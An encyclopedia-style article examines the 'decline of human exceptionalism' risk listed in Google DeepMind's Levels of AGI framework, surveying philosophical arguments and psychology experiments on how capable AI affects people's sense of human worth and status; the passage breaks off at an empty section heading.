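# Decline of human exceptionalism as a risk in Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework

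## What the framework says about human exceptionalism

Levels of AGI is a framework that ranks artificial intelligence (AI) systems by how well they perform compared with people, and across how many kinds of task. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means an AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Eight researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the framework in November 2023. The lead author, Meredith Ringel Morris, works on human-computer interaction. Another author, Shane Legg, had helped popularize the term AGI two decades earlier.

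Human exceptionalism, the belief that humans are unique and stand above other beings, is far older than the framework, which mentions it in only one table cell. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) lists "societal-scale ennui" (listlessness across a whole society), "mass labor displacement" and "decline of human exceptionalism" as examples of what may go wrong when an AI takes the lead in expert work. It does not define the last phrase.

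### Ranking systems by ability

In 2023 some researchers expected AI to outperform people broadly within about a decade, while others thought chatbots were already AGIs. Morris and colleagues reviewed nine definitions of AGI, including the Turing test and the charter of the AI company OpenAI, and proposed a series of levels instead of a single threshold. They argue that a system should be judged by what it can do, not how it does it, so it could reach the highest level without consciousness or anything like human understanding. They also count abilities that nobody uses, so an AI that could replace most office workers would still be an AGI if the law kept it out of offices.

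| Performance level | Standard | Narrow systems rated there in 2023 | General systems rated there in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | n/a | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | level with an unskilled human, or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | none |
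| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4: Virtuoso (now Exceptional) | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none |

The percentiles refer to people who have the relevant skill. A system's English prose, for example, is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A narrow system does one clearly defined task or a small set of them. A general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Its rating is a minimum, so Expert AGI would have to match or beat 90% of skilled adults at *most* cognitive tasks and might do far better at some.

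The framework does not specify which tasks a test of generality should include, or how many. It describes what a good test would look like but does not provide one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of settling claims about AGI, finds that the step from human percentiles to levels still needs further specification. The framework also sorts generality into only two columns, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected in 2025 to treating generality as all or nothing, and proposed five levels of it. The objection has some force for a risk about human standing, since the framework does not distinguish the many stages between a machine that beats people at one thing and a machine that beats them at most things.

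The framework's chatbot ratings are out of date. *Levels of AGI* rated the leading language models of September 2023 Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics. AI systems have since proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force (the forced Navier–Stokes problem) and devised faster algorithms for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues cite both results in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), another Google DeepMind report, when they ask what happens once such work costs a few dollars.

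### Ranking systems by their role

A second table covers autonomy, meaning here the part an AI plays in a task. This topic is close to Morris's specialty. In *HCI for AGI*, Morris (2025) argues that research on human-computer interaction can keep advanced AI useful to people and help limit its harms.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | the human does everything | sketching with a pencil | those of the status quo |
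| 1: AI as a Tool | the human has full control and hands over routine chores | grammar checker | de-skilling; disruption of established industries |
| 2: AI as a Consultant | the AI does substantial work, but only on request | summarizing documents | over-trust; radicalization; targeted manipulation |
| 3: AI as a Collaborator | human and AI work as equals | a chess player training with a chess program | anthropomorphization; rapid societal change |
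| 4: AI as an Expert | the AI leads and the human assists | scientific discovery | societal-scale ennui; mass labor displacement; decline of human exceptionalism |
| 5: AI as an Agent | the AI works alone | autonomous personal assistant | misalignment; concentration of power |

In the Levels of AGI framework, higher performance "unlocks" greater autonomy for AI systems, meaning that people can successfully give them larger roles, but people can still choose to give them smaller ones.

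Nearly all the evidence for how the framework treats human exceptionalism is in the wording of its AI as an Expert row. The row describes the division of work as "AI drives interaction; human provides guidance & feedback or performs subtasks". Its example is "Using an AI system to advance scientific discovery (e.g., protein-folding)". The column for unlocking levels lists the role as possible with Virtuoso Narrow AI and likely with Expert AGI. (Expert AGI is a level of ability, whereas AI as an Expert is a role.) The row then lists three risks.

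Of the three risks, only job displacement is also discussed in the running text. Morris and colleagues expect it, along with economic disruption, at the Expert AGI level, as machines become able to substitute for human labor in one industry after another. Ennui and human exceptionalism don't come up again in the discussion of risk, the conclusion or the impact statement. The column only gives examples of risks, so it would be unwise to read a worked-out theory into the four words "decline of human exceptionalism," which could mean several things.

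### What might decline

The table entry on human exceptionalism could refer to any of three beliefs, which people can hold separately. *Superiority in ability* is the factual claim that humans surpass everything else at thinking, creating or knowing. *Sense of worth* is people's feeling that humans, themselves included, matter and have a special place. *Moral priority* is the ethical claim that human interests or lives count for more than those of other beings.

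If the authors meant superiority in ability, the entry nearly restates the performance table. Each performance level that a general system reaches weakens the claim that humans are superior, and at the Superhuman level the claim is false by definition, at least for the cognitive tasks that the levels cover. It would then be odd to call the decline of this belief a risk of one particular way of using AI. Losing a belief that has become false is also no great loss in itself, so calling it a risk would require showing what else is lost with it.

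The sense-of-worth reading fits the neighboring entries better, since ennui is also about how people feel about their lives. A person's sense of worth doesn't necessarily track their ability. A mediocre pianist may not feel diminished by the existence of great ones, and someone who still outperforms every machine may feel useless.

Moral priority is the hardest to connect with the row. A program that predicts protein shapes gives nobody a reason to rank human lives lower, unless they thought that human lives ranked high *because* humans were the best at such things. People who ground moral priority in consciousness or the capacity to suffer can read the whole performance table without changing their minds, because Morris and colleagues deliberately leave those qualities out of it. (The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to the very word "superhuman" for systems rated on tasks.)

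The "-ism" in "human exceptionalism" suggests a belief, so strictly speaking its decline is a change in what people think or feel, not in human ability. But people use the word loosely, and the authors may have too.

### Why the risk appears at this level

Morris and colleagues give no reason for placing the entry where they do, so any explanation is an inference from the rest of the paper. If the risk is to people's sense of worth, two explanations are plausible. The *comparison explanation* is that people's sense of worth falls because they know that a machine does better, whoever is in charge. The *role explanation* is that it falls because they become the machine's assistants in work they used to lead.

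*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) raises the comparison directly by asking what it means for you as a human being, money aside, if an AI does your job better than you. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a classification of AI risks, includes a category similar to the role explanation, the loss of human agency and autonomy. This category covers people who delegate key decisions to AI and may end up feeling disempowered or unable to shape a fulfilling life.

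The layout of the table favors the role explanation, though only mildly. The entry appears among the autonomy levels, at the first level where the AI leads and the human helps. One level below, the two are equals, and the example there is a chess player training with a chess program. By the authors' own ratings the chess program Stockfish is Superhuman. If being outclassed were enough to bring on the decline, chess would be an obvious place to record it, yet the risks listed at that level are anthropomorphization and rapid societal change. (Losing to a machine at one board game may of course be too small a thing to shake anyone's view of humanity.)

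The table's unlocking column suggests that the AI's ability could also be the cause. The role becomes likely with Expert AGI, which by definition does at least as well as nine in ten skilled adults at most cognitive tasks. By then, most professionals would know that a machine matches or beats them, whatever role it plays. Because "Levels of AGI" ties autonomy to ability, the table can't be used to tell whether the role or the ability is responsible.

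Morris and colleagues recommend choosing the level of autonomy with care, and they stress that it need not be the highest a system allows. Even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, for example, people may want a fully manual one to teach a learner, hold a licensing exam, cope with failed sensors, or because they like driving. The general reasons they give for the "No AI" level are education, enjoyment, assessment and safety. They do not list protecting people's standing, though enjoyment is close to it.

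If the role explanation is right, the remedy addresses the cause, because a laboratory could consult the AI only on request and leave its scientists leading the work. If the comparison explanation is right, the remedy may fail. The paper's principle is that ability counts whether or not anyone uses it, and people would still know what the AI can do when it is switched off. The remedy might even sharpen the comparison, because scientists would be leading only because they were allowed to, knowing that the work would go better if the AI led.

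*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* takes up a further difficulty, which the philosopher John Danaher calls the "severance problem". Many people want their efforts to make a difference, so that the world would be worse had they not acted. Automation cuts this connection between effort and outcome. Holding the AI back restores it only in part, since anyone could still turn the AI on and get the same result without the human effort.

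Sport is the standard counterexample to the idea that comparison with superior machines always harms people. The same paper acknowledges that superhuman machines have done little damage to human excellence and meaning in sport. This may not hold for work such as radiology, because spectators and athletes care about a contest between people, while a patient mostly cares whether the diagnosis is right.

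Even if the role explanation is right, someone has to be willing to choose the lower level. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues that as AI outperforms people in one area of life after another, it will reach a tipping point where relying on human decisions, creativity or leadership no longer makes sense. A hospital that kept doctors in the lead to protect their self-respect would then make worse decisions. Institutions could still make the choice that Morris and colleagues describe, but fewer could justify it.

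### The case of AlphaFold

AlphaFold is a Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. Morris and colleagues rate it Superhuman Narrow AI because it does this one task "above the level of the world's top scientists". Their row for AI as an Expert requires only Virtuoso Narrow AI, a lower level, and uses protein folding as its example. Together, the two tables imply that the conditions for a decline of human exceptionalism already held in one field when the paper came out in 2023, and that biologists could have been experiencing that decline at the time.

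The inference is fairly direct, but the paper gives a reason to doubt it. The authors write that for every kind of narrow AI, risks "likely stem more from human actions", such as misuse. Harm to people's sense of worth merely because a program is very good does not fit easily into that category.

It is also unclear whether AlphaFold leads research. A biologist picks the protein, submits the sequence and decides what to do with the predicted shape. That looks more like AI as a Consultant, which does substantial work when asked. The example in the row may refer to a larger AI-led research program, since Morris and colleagues do not name AlphaFold there. If it does refer to AlphaFold, the case fits the comparison explanation much better than the role explanation, because AlphaFold outdid biologists at a prized task while they stayed in charge of their research. Evidence of how biologists felt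 about this would help decide between the two explanations, but Morris and colleagues offer none.

### Later versions

The September 2025 version of the paper leaves the risk entry unchanged. It renames the fourth performance level from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" and keeps the 2023 chatbot ratings, which by then described two-year-old models.

Google DeepMind's later work on measurement still compares AI with people. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) study jaggedness, the tendency of AI models to match experts at some hard tasks while failing at others that most people find simple. They call it "an inherently anthropocentric concept", since a model looks uneven only against a human pattern of strengths. In their worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1.99 standard deviations above the average of human experts on a mathematics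 competition and 1.02 below the human average on a set of visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scores 0.47 above the human average on the same puzzles. These two tests are limited evidence, and the paper includes them only to illustrate a method, but they show how AI might surpass people one task at a time, with the remaining human leads lasting until about the next model release.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) is a fuller successor to the performance table. Its authors include Morris, Legg and Allan Dafoe from the 2023 paper, and it again considers what a system can do, not how it does it. It divides cognition into ten faculties, from perception and memory to problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks to AI systems and to people, then chart where each system falls in the human range for each faculty, which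 would produce a profile instead of a single grade.

The comparison group has also changed, from adults with the relevant skill in 2023 to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. This standard is easier to meet in any specialized field, so a system could rank at the top while leading specialists still outperform it in their own work. Burnell and colleagues warn that no practical sample will capture the full range of human ability.

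They also write that a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans "would mark a historic moment and a philosophical milestone". This is the closest they come to discussing human exceptionalism, and they do not say which philosophical question the milestone would settle or reopen. The new framework has no autonomy levels and does not discuss ennui, job displacement or the standing of humans, so nothing in it replaces the 2023 table entry.

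The definition of superintelligence, the top of the scale, has also changed. Morris and colleagues defined it as a general system that outperforms every individual human. Genewein and colleagues, who again include Legg and Dafoe, describe it as a system more capable than large organizations of humans. The newer definition allows for a stage missing from the 2023 scale, in which no single person can match the system but people working together still can.

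## Arguments over whether the decline would be a harm

Morris and colleagues list the decline of human exceptionalism as a risk but don't explain why it would be bad. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued over whether it would be, often without specifying whether human exceptionalism means a belief in humans' superior ability, a sense of human worth or a belief in humans' moral priority.

### Earlier blows to human self-regard

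The mathematician Alan Turing addressed this worry in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that introduced the Turing test. One of the objections he considered to the idea that machines could think, which he called "Heads in the Sand", was that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope they are impossible. Turing thought this too weak to need refuting and suggested that people who felt it needed consolation, perhaps from the transmigration of souls. That is a fair answer to anyone who denies that machines can think because they would hate it to be true, but it doesn't address the concern that people will be worse off for knowing that machines can think.

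Turing also guessed that intellectual people would mind most, because they "value the power of thinking more highly than others" and so are more likely to base their belief in human superiority on it. This matters when weighing testimony about AI and human worth, since nearly all of it comes from people who do intellectual work.

Three decades earlier Freud (1920), in *One of the Difficulties of Psycho-Analysis*, listed three wounds that science had inflicted on "mankind's self-love". Copernicus moved the earth from the center of the universe, Darwin made humans one animal among others, and psychoanalysis showed that the conscious self is "not master in its own house". Freud was explaining why people disliked psychoanalysis, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi calls the list "blatantly self-serving". But Floridi (2014), in *Rebooting Philosophy*, adds a fourth revolution, with Turing as its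 champion, in which machines have come to rival our intelligent behavior and our choices have proved easy to predict and manipulate. Floridi (2009), in *The Information Society and Its Philosophy*, had already described humans as information-processing organisms "significantly but not dramatically different" from smart artifacts.

Freud wrote that people had taken the earth's central position as "a visible mark of its dominance", so Copernicus's astronomy hurt their pride. Few people now feel smaller because the earth goes around the sun, but AI may be harder to get over. Copernicus's discovery did not affect people's abilities or jobs. After Darwin, people could still base their special status on being the cleverest animals, but AI threatens that basis.

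### Dilution of human status

The most direct argument that the decline would be a harm comes from Google DeepMind itself. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer, and not as a fact waiting for someone to discover it. They think it would sometimes be useful to give an AI part of the bundle. A court could then seize the funds of a harmful AI whose owner had died, for example. But they also see a danger, which can be set out in steps:

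1. Societies decide who counts as a person and what protection that status brings.
2. Where societies have denied people full personhood, the denial has served to justify exploitation and violence.
3. Admitting non-humans to the category may dilute the unique status of humans.
4. So extending personhood to AI could lead to dehumanization.

This argument is mainly about moral priority, or what people owe to humans because they are persons. Its third step is the weak one. Leibo and colleagues say only that it "may" hold, and the history in the second step gives it little support, because the harm there came from excluding people rather than from including anyone else. Their own examples also count against it. Under maritime law a ship can be arrested and sued, and New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, yet neither seems to have made people value human life less. They also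 propose separating the rights and duties that come with personhood, so that an AI could be liable for damage without having a vote.

Unlike ships and rivers, however, AIs might compete with people. Leibo and colleagues imagine a world so full of convincing fakes that proof of being a particular human becomes valuable. Poor people might sell their biometric credentials to wealthy AIs, and others might then distrust poor people in general, suspecting that they had sold theirs or soon would. This is the most specific mechanism in the paper, and it is unpleasant because some humans would lose standing relative to others.

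It does not require anyone to regard an AI as a person, though. Neither does the paper's other scenario, in which an assistant runs someone's schedule, then drafts their emails, then suggests their goals, until the human only approves its plans. Capable AI and busy people would be enough for this to happen. This scenario is closer to the role explanation, since the human ends up in the assistant's role.

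These arguments reflect a disagreement about whether a society can lose human dignity. Leibo and colleagues describe dignity as a social technology, a "debate stopper" that rules out treating people as mere means. If they are right, a society could lose it through carelessness. Someone who thinks people have dignity because of what they are would say that no decision about AI can reduce it, though such decisions could make people worse at respecting it. Both views support much the same caution in practice.

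### Severed effort and lost achievement

Danaher's severance problem is another argument that the decline would be a harm. Automation breaks the link between human effort and outcomes, so if people find meaning in helping to bring about good things, they lose a source of it even when the world improves in every other way. Life & Letters (2026), a University of Texas magazine, quotes Bill Gates on the same fear. If we solved hunger and disease and the world grew more peaceful, Gates asks, "What purpose would humans have then?"

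Danaher and Nyholm, in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap*, work out what would be lost. They propose that an achievement is greater when:

- the result is more valuable;
- the person contributed more to it, and not through luck;
- it cost the person more effort, time or stress;
- the person took it on voluntarily.

They then distinguish ways of working with machines. Engineers may design a car that robots build, or technicians may keep the robots running. In what they call "order-following" collaboration, an algorithm designs the car and people put it together. This is close to the framework's row for AI as an Expert, where the AI leads and the human performs subtasks. The car may be excellent, and the work hard and freely chosen, but the workers have contributed little to what makes the car good, so if they feel diminished, they are right. This argument gives the role explanation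 a philosophical basis that the framework lacks.

This account gives much less support to the comparison explanation, that people feel diminished simply because a machine does better. None of the four conditions depends on whether anyone else could have done the job better. Yet Danaher and Nyholm open with a case of this kind. Lee Sedol, an eighteen-time world champion at the board game Go, lost 4–1 to DeepMind's AlphaGo program in 2016 and retired in 2019, saying that he was no longer "at the top" even if he became number one. Nobody had made Lee a machine's assistant, and a victory over another human in 2018 would have met the four conditions as well as one in 2008. Either Lee was wrong about what he had lost, or being the best is a separate good, which a machine can take away without changing anyone's work.

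In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) argues that people should hasten their own obsolescence at work, since work is bad for most of them most of the time. But he sees five threats in automating the rest of life: blocked achievement, a more opaque world, distraction, manipulation, and a slide into receiving benefits without doing anything to bring them about. His preferred answer is a "Virtual Utopia", in which people pursue their projects in worlds that technology sustains. Danaher and Nyholm's conditions for achievement leave room for this, since they count Lee's victories at Go as achievements even though who won made no objective difference to the world. Games would not, however, restore a part in discovering truths or curing diseases, and Danaher had earlier conceded that a life without that part looks poorer.

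Automation also threatens less of life than the argument implies. Most people never discover a cure, and many of the efforts that matter to them are valuable partly because of who makes them. An audiobook, for example, doesn't replace a father reading to his daughter at bedtime. Automation can also let people achieve things they lacked the skill or money to do, as when someone who cannot program builds a useful piece of software. The loss would be greatest for people whose purpose in life is to produce results that others need, such as scientists and engineers.

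The economist Tyler Cowen and Avital Balwit, chief of staff at the AI company Anthropic, expressed a more personal version of the worry in May 2025. Their essay in The Free Press, an American news site, was about how AI will change what it means to be human. The site's editor described its subject as "the most profound identity crisis humanity has ever faced" and how to survive it (Weiss, 2025, *Join Bari Weiss, Tyler Cowen, and Avital Balwit to Talk AI*). In a passage reprinted on Cowen's blog (Marginal Revolution, 2025, *How will AI change what it means to be human?*), Balwit recalls writing 2,000 words an hour. She describes that skill as obsolete and says Anthropic's model, Claude, now easily does "what used to make me feel uniquely valuable".

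The implied argument is that people build their identities on what they do unusually well, AI will soon do those things better, and people will then no longer know who they are. Balwit's case supports the explanation that the sense of loss comes from comparison with AI, since Balwit felt it while still in charge of the work and still writing better than the models.

But the skill had set Balwit apart from other people, most of whom never wrote 2,000 good words in an hour and did not feel worthless for it. Balwit describes losing a personal distinction rather than humanity's place above other beings. Cowen and Balwit can extend that loss to a crisis for humanity only if most people build their identities on a rare intellectual skill. That may be true in an AI laboratory, but it is much less likely of people who would describe themselves first as somebody's mother, a Muslim or a Liverpool supporter.

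### Worth without performance

The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks it is a mistake to base human worth on performance. Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, recounts asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at a 2023 conference how a system with no conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. Vallor argues that the most important parts of being human are conscious experience, feeling and moral understanding, and that AI has none of these. On this view, calling AI "superhuman" implies that it exceeds humans altogether, which hides what people value in themselves and encourages them to devalue human agency and autonomy.

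Vallor argues that the way others talk about AI lowers people's sense of worth, regardless of what AI can do. If she is right, the framework contributes to one of its own listed risks by naming its top performance level "Superhuman".

The framework's definition is a good answer to part of Vallor's argument. A Superhuman system outperforms every human at its tasks, whether or not it is conscious, so Morris and colleagues could accept everything Vallor says about what matters most in being human. They use "Superhuman" in roughly the sense in which a crane has superhuman strength.

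A technical paper's definition of a word has little effect on how a newspaper or a senator uses it, and Vallor mostly objects to their use. Whether the word lowers anyone's view of human beings is an empirical question, and Vallor offers no measurements. Morris and colleagues could easily change the label, since they have already renamed the level below.

Vallor's list of human qualities also mixes some that tests can partly measure with others they can't. Feeling pain or love is not a task, so no score can show that a machine does it better. But empathy and moral intelligence show up partly in behavior, so a test could compare a chatbot with a counselor at recognizing distress or giving sound moral advice, and the chatbot might score higher. Vallor also writes that the most ordinary human "does vastly more" than the most powerful AI system, which sounds like a claim about performance and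 gets weaker with every generation of models.

Consciousness is the safer basis for human worth, but it does not support human exceptionalism, because dogs also feel pain. If a future AI were conscious, humans would be no less conscious than before and, on Vallor's view, no less valuable. Someone who follows Vallor can therefore keep a sense of worth while giving up the claim that humans are exceptional.

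### The decline as a correction

Tanya Klowden, who studies art, and the mathematician Terence Tao think that giving up this claim would be an improvement. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026), they compare the belief that human intelligence is the center of the cognitive universe with the old belief that the earth is the center of the physical one. Astronomers made progress once they treated the earth as one planet among many, and Klowden and Tao propose doing the same with minds. Human and artificial intelligence would belong to the same basic category, with many differences, and nobody would need to argue over which is the center. One benefit would be the ability to view human thinking from the outside, which was hard when there was no comparable intelligence to view it from.

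They hold this view partly because they reject the alternative, which gives human intellect a special status that no machine could share however well it performed. They warn that this could turn into a "god of the gaps" philosophy. The phrase comes from theology, where it describes a defense of God that relies on whatever science has not yet explained. Here the gaps are the things AI can't yet do. People once treated chess and the Turing test as good measures of intelligence, but largely dropped each one when programs began to succeed at it.

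For example, in their own paper they judged in March 2026 that deep mathematical conjectures were still out of reach for a completely autonomous AI. By September, AI agents had solved the forced Navier–Stokes problem. Anyone who had based a case for human uniqueness on solving such conjectures would have needed a new argument within six months.

The "Copernican" view mainly concerns superiority in ability and does little to challenge the other two beliefs. Klowden and Tao point out that people can accept that the earth has no special importance in the universe and still put its problems first, because they live there. By analogy, people can stay attached to human thinking and concerns without claiming that they are objectively central.

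The analogy with astronomy is weakest on the points that worry people most. AI could take people's jobs or be given authority in places such as hospitals, and the discovery that Earth is one planet among several raised neither problem. A person can accept that human intelligence has no privileged position and still object to being ruled or replaced by another kind. Klowden and Tao would not disagree, since they reject the idea that AI makes human contributions pointless and warn that people who handed over all their thinking might become unable to monitor or even understand the machines in charge.

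### Moral priority without superiority

To some philosophers, putting human concerns first merely because they are human looks like prejudice. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, argues in *The Moral Circle* (2025) that a being deserves some moral consideration if there is a realistic chance that it matters, for instance because it may be able to suffer. Many animals meet this standard, and some future AI systems might. Even if one human matters more than one animal, Sebo argues, animals vastly outnumber humans, so human interests should not automatically come first.

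In *The Arrogant Ape* (2025), the primatologist Christine Webb disputes the belief that humans are far more capable than other animals, which is often used to support the belief that humans matter more. She argues that researchers have tended to compare captive apes with free humans, using tasks that suit humans, and that this makes the gap in ability look larger than it is.

Neither argument depends on AI outperforming humans. If Sebo is right, people exaggerated human moral priority long before computers existed, and a decline in that priority would benefit chickens and fish, whatever its effect on humans. Sebo's conclusion is compatible with Leibo and colleagues' warning, because widening a moral category could protect those it newly includes while weakening protection for those it already covered.

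The best-known defense of partiality to humans is "The Human Prejudice", an essay by the British philosopher Bernard Williams, published posthumously in 2006. Williams argues that humans matter to humans, and that caring about someone because they are a fellow human is a basic part of ethical life that needs no further justification. He does not claim that humans matter most from the point of view of the universe, because he doesn't believe the universe has one. He imagines aliens who are wiser and more capable than humans and who conclude, after fair-minded reflection, that the world would be better without us. Williams thinks the proper question at that point is "Which side are you on?", and that a human who worked through the aliens' reasoning and sided with them would have missed something.

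Williams's alien example suits the AI case well, because the aliens are superior and human loyalty survives anyway. The usual objection is that racists can also ask which side you are on. Williams answers that racists have seldom offered skin color by itself as their reason. He says they have invented others, such as stupidity or dishonesty, whereas "she's a human being" does work as a reason by itself. That is a good observation about how people argue, but it doesn't show that the reason is a good one or how much extra weight humans may give themselves. The loyalty Williams defends would justify rescuing a child before a dog, but it would not obviously justify factory farming.

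### From lost superiority to lost worth

Most of the fear about the decline of human exceptionalism depends on the inference that humans are worth less than they were because they used to surpass everything else at thinking and AI now surpasses them. This follows only if humans have their worth *because they rank first* in ability. Worth that depended only on being able to think would be unchanged, since people can think as well as they could before.

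The premise that people's worth comes from their rank in ability is hard to believe. It would make a brilliant surgeon worth more than her patient, which hardly anyone accepts. A defender could reply that only the rank of the whole species counts and that every member shares in it. But then a cleverer species in a distant galaxy would lower the worth of everyone on earth, even if nobody here knew it existed.

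The premise might still describe how some people feel. Someone can believe, on reflection, that worth has nothing to do with rank and still be miserable at coming second to a machine. That misery is a harm even if it rests on a mistake. Lee and Balwit both reacted to losing their own high rank, and neither concluded that human beings in general matter less.

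## Experiments on how capable machines change people's view of humans

Lee and Balwit each had a rare talent to lose, so their reactions may not be typical. Psychologists have tested larger groups of ordinary people, usually by showing them a capable machine, or an article about one, then asking for their views of humans.

### The AI Effect

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, psychologists at Stanford University, noticed that people often seemed defensive when they discussed AlphaGo's victories. The talk would turn to "what the AI couldn't yet do", as Santoro puts it in an article by Simmons (2023), *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*. The two suspected that people were changing their criteria for being human to keep AI out, much as social groups define themselves against outsiders. They ran five studies with 5,111 participants in total, using a list of 20 attributes:

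- **Shared with AI:** calculating, reasoning logically, following rules, remembering and predicting; using language and communicating; recognizing faces, hearing sounds and sensing temperature.
- **Distinctive to humans:** having culture, beliefs, humor, desires, a personality and relationships; being moral and spiritual; feeling happy and feeling love.

They checked this split by asking 200 people how capable humans and AI were on each of the 20 attributes. Respondents put humans ahead on all of them, by a little on the shared attributes and by a lot on the distinctive ones.

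In the main test, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings, which Santoro and Monin call the AI Effect. The effect held up in further studies that tested whether it came from thinking of a non-human thing as humanlike or from participants guessing what the researchers wanted. Just mentioning AI advances was enough to produce it.

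People who read about AI gave more weight to love and humor than other people did, but considered logic just as essential to being human. The researchers had expected the attributes that humans share with AI, such as logic, to lose value.

Santoro and Monin propose that people redefine human uniqueness when something challenges it. A simpler possibility is that any comparison brings differences to mind. Someone who has just read about wolves might call tameness essential to being a dog without feeling that dogs' uniqueness was threatened. The survey of 200 people gives this some support, since they thought humans were still ahead of AI even at doing computations. If the main participants thought the same, few of them believed that AI had overtaken humans at anything.

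On either explanation, the AI Effect looks more like a way of keeping human exceptionalism than a sign of its decline, but the effect may not last. In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Santoro and Monin say they collected their data in the months before ChatGPT made language models famous. They ask whether people will get used to AI advances or keep finding new ways to set humans apart as items move from the distinctive list to the shared one.

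### Assimilation-induced dehumanization

In other experiments, some machines lowered people's view of humans. In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) report that machines with social and emotional abilities led people to see other humans as having less of a mind and to treat them worse.

They explain this by assimilation. People judge a category partly by whichever example is fresh in their minds, so someone who has just thought about a politician in a scandal trusts politicians in general less. A machine that seems to understand feelings looks enough like a person to serve as an example when people judge humans. But people still think the machine has much less of a mind than a person, so it lowers their judgment of humans.

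Four of their five main studies tested this directly. In the table, the group that saw the more emotional machine is listed first. The effect size, *d*, is the gap between the groups in standard deviations, and 0.2 is usually considered small.

| Study | People | What the groups saw | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 | a robot dancing, or the same robot doing parkour | support for harsh treatment of workers (1–7): 3.04 against 2.64, *d* = 0.38 |
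| 3 | 651 | an AI therapist, or a program that summarizes surveys | dehumanization of people in general (1–7): 3.12 against 2.86, *d* = 0.21 |
| 4 | 280 | an article calling AI empathetic, or one stressing its emotional limits | humanness of a stranger (0–100): 77.8 against 83.4, *d* = 0.27; chose an Amazon gift card: 65% against 52% |
| 5 | 331 | a virtual assistant that adapts to customers' emotions, or one that summarizes their details | humanness of a human operator (0–100): 83.7 against 88.3, *d* = 0.23; gave a 25-cent bonus to staff: 37% against 50% |

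Study 4 shows the mechanism most clearly. Participants placed AI and a random stranger on a scale from an object with no intelligence to a mature human. The article about empathetic AI raised AI's position from 26.6 to 40.9 and lowered the stranger's by about 6 points. Participants then read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose between gift cards from Amazon and Costco. Kim and McGill treated choosing Amazon as a sign that the conditions bothered people less.

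These choices had real consequences, so they are more convincing evidence than opinions about imaginary factories. But they have other possible explanations. In Study 5, the donations supported the mental health of customer service staff. Someone who had just read that a virtual assistant could meet customers' emotional needs might reasonably have thought the staff needed less help.

In Study 1, both groups had about equally favorable attitudes toward humans in general, but participants who had watched the robot dance were more willing to give factory workers meal-replacement shakes instead of meals. That is closer to a change in moral priority than to a loss of worth. The result also gives some support to Leibo and colleagues' warning that admitting machines to a human category may dilute it, although Kim and McGill studied the category of beings with minds, not legal personhood.

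### A robot with superhuman vision

Study 2 produced the opposite result under one condition. Kim and McGill showed 451 people the robot either dancing or doing parkour. Half of each group also read that the robot could see infrared, ultraviolet, X-rays and heat. Participants then rated people in general on eight items, such as whether a person would be "mechanical and cold, like a robot". Higher scores meant participants saw people as less human.

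| | Ordinary robot | Robot with superhuman vision |
|---|---|---|
| Dancing | 3.32 | 2.83 |
| Parkour | 2.99 | 3.16 |

The ordinary robot's dancing made people seem less human, as in Study 1 (*d* = 0.32), but when the robot also had superhuman vision, its dancing made them seem more human (*d* = 0.37). Kim and McGill call this a contrast effect. When an example is too extreme to belong to a category, people use it as a standard for judging the category, so other people seem more human when compared with a machine that has X-ray vision.

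The researchers designed the study partly to test whether people think less of humans because machines outdo them. If so, the robot with superior abilities should have lowered people's view of humans further, but it did not. This result counts against a simple version of the comparison explanation.

The robot experiment is weaker evidence about expert-level AI. The robot's ability to see heat marked it as a different kind of thing, but it didn't outperform people at a skill they spend years learning. An AI that diagnoses illness better than doctors is less clearly a different kind of thing. Contrast can also lower people's opinion of themselves, depending on what they are judging. Kim and McGill cite an earlier experiment in which people rated themselves as less athletic after comparing themselves with Michael Jordan. Similarly, an AI that far surpasses people at mathematics could make them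 feel more human but also lower their opinion of their own mathematical ability.

Study 3 included a medical program, closer to an expert, that combined scans and patient conversations to make diagnoses and plan treatment. Participants thought it was better at planning and acting than the survey program, but no more able to feel. Their dehumanization scores were 2.92 for the medical program and 2.86 for the survey program, which was not a significant difference. So intelligence without apparent feeling did not lower their view of people. AlphaFold probably wouldn't either, though a chatbot that gives expert medical advice in a sympathetic voice might.

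### People's view of their own minds

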